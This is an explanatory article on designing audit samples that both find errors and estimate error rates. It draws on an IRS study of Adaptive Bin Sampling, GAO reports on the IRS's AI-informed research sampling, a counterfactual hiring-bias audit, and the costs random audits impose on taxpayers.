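The simplest way to both catch and measure errors is to use two samples. Investigators choose one, and the auditor draws the other at random from the whole frame and bases the estimate only on that. Investigators can then follow tips and hunches, because nobody needs to know how likely they were to choose a case. The drawback is that most of the reviews don't contribute to the estimate.

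Alternatively, the auditor can review every decision in the top class, such as the large refunds in the earlier example, and draw a random sample from the rest.

A single design can also have a dial between the aims. Suppose the auditor minimises Σ *p*ᵢ/πᵢ − *c* Σ πᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *c* is the value placed on finding an error. The same reasoning as for the square-root rule gives

πᵢ = √[*p*ᵢ / (μ − *cp*ᵢ)]

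The auditor chooses μ so that the probabilities add up to *n*, and sets a probability to one where the formula would exceed one or has no solution. With *c* = 0, this is the square-root rule. As *c* rises, the probabilities of sampling the riskiest decisions approach one.

The table applies these designs to the running example, with 1,000 reviews and accurate scores. The designs with targeted reviews use 500 of them on the high band.

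| Design | Average number of high-band reviews | Average number of errors found | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 1,000 | 300 | No estimate |
| Two separate samples | 505 | 155 | 0.49 |
| Top class and random sample of the rest | 503 | 155 | 0.45 |
| Dial at *c* = 0 | 61 | 33 | 0.28 |
| Dial turned up slightly | 168 | 64 | 0.29 |
| Dial turned up further | 389 | 127 | 0.34 |
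| Dial turned up to half the high band | 500 | 158 | 0.37 |
| Dial turned up to most of the high band | 800 | 243 | 0.59 |

At first, the auditor can catch more errors with little loss of precision. With 389 high-band reviews, the auditor finds more than ten times as many errors as with a simple random sample and estimates the error rate about as precisely. With 500, the standard error is only 0.37 points, compared with 0.64 for the over-concentrated allocation.

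The dial does better than the top class plus a random sample of the rest, mainly because it samples the middle band more heavily than the low one. Stratifying the sample of the rest would reduce the top-class design's standard error to 0.38 points. If the scores may be wrong, each of these designs also needs a minimum sampling probability.

### Two audit programmes at the US tax agency

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to test such a combined design on tax returns.

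The IRS draws separate samples for research audits and operational audits. Its National Research Program selects about 15,000 returns a year for research audits by stratified random sampling, and examiners check them almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used these audits. The IRS uses them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and to train a formula that scores returns for risk. Operational audits, which aim to collect unpaid tax, concentrate on specific issues and favour returns with high scores. The IRS does not use their findings in the scoring formula or in the estimate of individual underreporting.

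Henderson and colleagues used about 127,000 research audits for 2006 to 2014, with 500 values from each return. The average adjustment in the 2014 sample was $5,024, but $1,218 after weighting, because the IRS oversamples groups such as people with very high incomes.

The researchers treated each year's sample as the whole population of taxpayers. Each selection rule could choose 600 returns from a random 80% of the sample, more than 10,000 returns. The findings arrived a year late, so every rule started with two years of random selection. They ran each rule 20 times on different subsets.

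### Adaptive Bin Sampling step by step

Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS) combines a fully reviewed top class with a dial for the rest:

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses earlier audits to predict the adjustment for every return.
2. The computer selects the returns with the highest predictions with certainty. In the two best settings, these took up 480 of the 600 audits.
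3. It transforms the predictions with an exponential or S-shaped curve. A parameter α sets the steepness of the curve. A low α makes the later draw nearly uniform, and a high α directs it towards risky returns.
4. It groups returns with similar transformed predictions into strata. Each stratum must contain at least as many returns as there are audits left, in case every draw falls in the same one.
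5. Each stratum gets a chance of selection proportional to its average transformed prediction, with an optional minimum.
6. For each remaining audit, the computer draws a stratum and then picks a return from it at random, never the same return twice.
7. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives the average adjustment, and the model learns from all the findings before the next round.

If *m* audits remain after the second step, each return in a stratum with *N*ₕ returns and a selection chance of *q*ₕ has an inclusion probability of *mq*ₕ/*N*ₕ. For example, with 120 audits left, a return in a stratum with 5,000 returns and a 10% selection chance has an inclusion probability of 0.24% and a design weight of about 417.

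### Revenue, bias and variance

Henderson and colleagues compared ABS with three other rules. Greedy selection takes the 600 returns with the highest predictions. Optimistic selection adds a bonus where the trees disagree, so it also selects uncertain cases. A mixed rule selects 10% of its returns at random and the rest greedily. For these three rules, a model estimates the population average by predicting the adjustment for every return.

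The table gives the total tax found and the errors of the estimates, as percentages of the true average. A "no change" audit is one with an adjustment below $200.

| Selection | Estimate | Tax found, $ million | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Model | 43.6 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 21.5 | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | Model | 42.4 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 20.9 | 38.6% |
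| 10% random, 90% greedy | Model | 41.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 38.3% |
| 10% random, 90% greedy | Random part only | 41.3 | 4.3 | 37.4 | 40.8 | 38.3% |
| ABS, set for revenue | Horvitz–Thompson | 41.5 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 37.6% |
| ABS, set for precision | Horvitz–Thompson | 40.5 | 0.6 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 38.3% |
| All random | Sample average | 12.7 | 1.5 | 14.7 | 13.1 | 53.1% |

Greedy selection found the most tax, but its model-based estimate was off by 16.4% on average, probably because the model was trained mostly on returns it had predicted to be wrong. In its revenue setting, ABS found only 5% less tax than greedy selection, and the confidence intervals for revenue overlap. Twenty runs are too few to measure biases as small as those in the lower rows, so the proof is better evidence that ABS is unbiased. The figures for the random sample are inconsistent, because a typical error cannot be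 smaller than the standard deviation.

The random part of the mixed rule contains only 60 audits, while ABS makes 120 random draws. A fairer comparison is with a mixed rule that also selects 120 returns at random. That rule found $38.7 million with a standard deviation of 29.9%, so ABS in its precision setting found more money and had a lower standard deviation.

However, ABS was not accurate, even though it was unbiased. Its estimate had a standard deviation of 24.5%, so a 95% interval would extend about 48% either side. The model-based estimate from the mixed rule was biased, but its typical error was less than half as large. Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that their bias is small. That is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but ignoring the model wastes information from earlier years. A difference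 estimator could use the model's predictions and correct them with the ABS sample. Henderson and colleagues suggest future work on reusing information with a model's help.

### Who faced an audit under each rule

The rules that found more tax tended to choose taxpayers with higher incomes. Greedy and optimistic selection both chose more people with incomes above $1 million. The rules that found more tax also often chose people with incomes below $200,000 but business or farm receipts above that amount.

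Optimistic selection shifted audits furthest towards high incomes but found no more tax than greedy selection. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, so the rule favoured those returns for exploration. But some of the uncertainty may arise because adjustments vary widely among similar returns, and further audits would not remove it.

The experiment assumed that every audit costs the same, although complicated returns take longer to examine. It also left out deterrence. People who know they have no chance of being audited may stop complying, though Henderson and colleagues describe the evidence on deterrence as mixed.

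### What the IRS has done since

Henderson and colleagues say that the IRS is incorporating results from this and related research into its selection methods, but that no model from the study will directly select audits. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a pilot that uses AI to draw the research sample. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, the IRS chose 4,000 returns for 2019 with the new AI-informed method and another 4,000 with the old one. The 2020 sample of about 1,500 came entirely from the new method, and in 2021 the IRS chose 4,000 returns from two AI samples.

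Such a sample can still give an unbiased tax gap estimate if the IRS records the inclusion probabilities, so the omissions GAO found in the documentation matter. By August 2025, the IRS had documented its modelling choices and technical specifications, but it had paused work on a process for validating the models and had not completed its plan for evaluating the new sampling process.

Besides sampling error, estimates can be wrong because they assume that reviews are correct, which no sample design can guarantee. The IRS adjusts its estimate of underreporting by individuals to include what examiners miss, which raises it from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

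Staff cuts now threaten both kinds of audit. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* reports that the IRS research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI. Officials warned that fewer audits would mean less data for training models. The random programme still appears set to continue. *Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026), a section of the IRS manual revised in August, adds tracking codes for research returns up to tax year 2030.

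### A review rule built only to find harm

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a rule that only searches for errors. The software scores each job candidate twice, once with their actual attributes and once with their sex, race and age group changed to those of the advantaged group. A candidate counts as harmed if the system rejects them but would have advanced them with the changed attributes. Reviewers start with the candidates whose scores change most.

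Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for random review. But the data came from census records, not job applications. Barach trained a model to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and treated that prediction as a hiring decision. A second test used criminal justice records.

No person reviewed these cases either. The software computes harm for every decision, so it could list all the harmed candidates, 0.9% of the total, without ranking anyone by the size of the change. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the rule would find mistakes that only a reviewer can recognise.

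This kind of triage could not replace sampling for measurement, although Barach suggests that it could replace sampling. The top 5% of 14,653 test decisions is about 733 decisions, which include about 73 harmed candidates. If only a review could establish harm, the auditor would know that at least 0.5% of all decisions were harmful, but could not set a useful upper limit. The rule also misses candidates whom the system wrongly rejects for other reasons, or through proxies for race or sex that nobody gave the software.

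Reviewing the top 1% finds half of the harmed candidates, and the next 586 reviews find only about seven more. Moving 200 of those 586 reviews to a random sample of the remaining decisions would miss two or three of the harmed candidates this rule finds. If the random sample contained no harmed candidates, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that harm affected less than about 1.5% of the decisions outside the top class.

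### The burden of random reviews

Random reviews fall mainly on people whose cases were right. In *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* (2024), the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, calls randomly audited taxpayers "guinea pigs". They often pay for professional help, spend considerable time gathering documents and suffer stress so that the IRS can improve its formulas. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, 53% of random audits led to no change, against about 38% under ABS.

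Few people are affected. The 2014 research sample contained about one return in 10,000, whereas the IRS audited 0.3% of all filers for tax year 2021 (Sahadi, 2026, *What are your chances of being audited now that the IRS is using AI?*). An earlier version of the compensation proposal (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024) also acknowledges that random audits help the IRS focus later audits, which may spare other compliant taxpayers.

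Without random reviews, errors that the score misses can go unnoticed. The misread form, for example, produces 400 wrong claims a month that the score rates as safe. If all 1,000 reviews go to the high band, reviewers never see the form. A new model trained on their findings has no examples of it and may continue to rate those claims as safe. If 100 reviews a month went to a uniform sample instead, reviewers would find about 29 fewer errors each month, but they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one error on the form within a year. Correcting the fault would then prevent 400 errors a month.

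The tax study only partly supports this argument. Greedy selection found the most tax even though its model learned mainly from its own choices. Models that learned only from the random part of a mixed sample found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than models that learned from all the findings. The inspector general's report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (TIGTA, 2025) similarly recommends learning from past examinations. Findings from targeted audits can therefore improve a score, at least where random selection provided the first two years of data and returns varied widely. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population.

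If reviewers can check decisions from the file, the organisation seems justified in permanently setting aside a share of reviews for randomly chosen cases, so that it can measure what targeted reviews leave out. Where a review means months of questions for the person concerned, the organisation should keep that share small and pay the person's costs when it finds nothing wrong.
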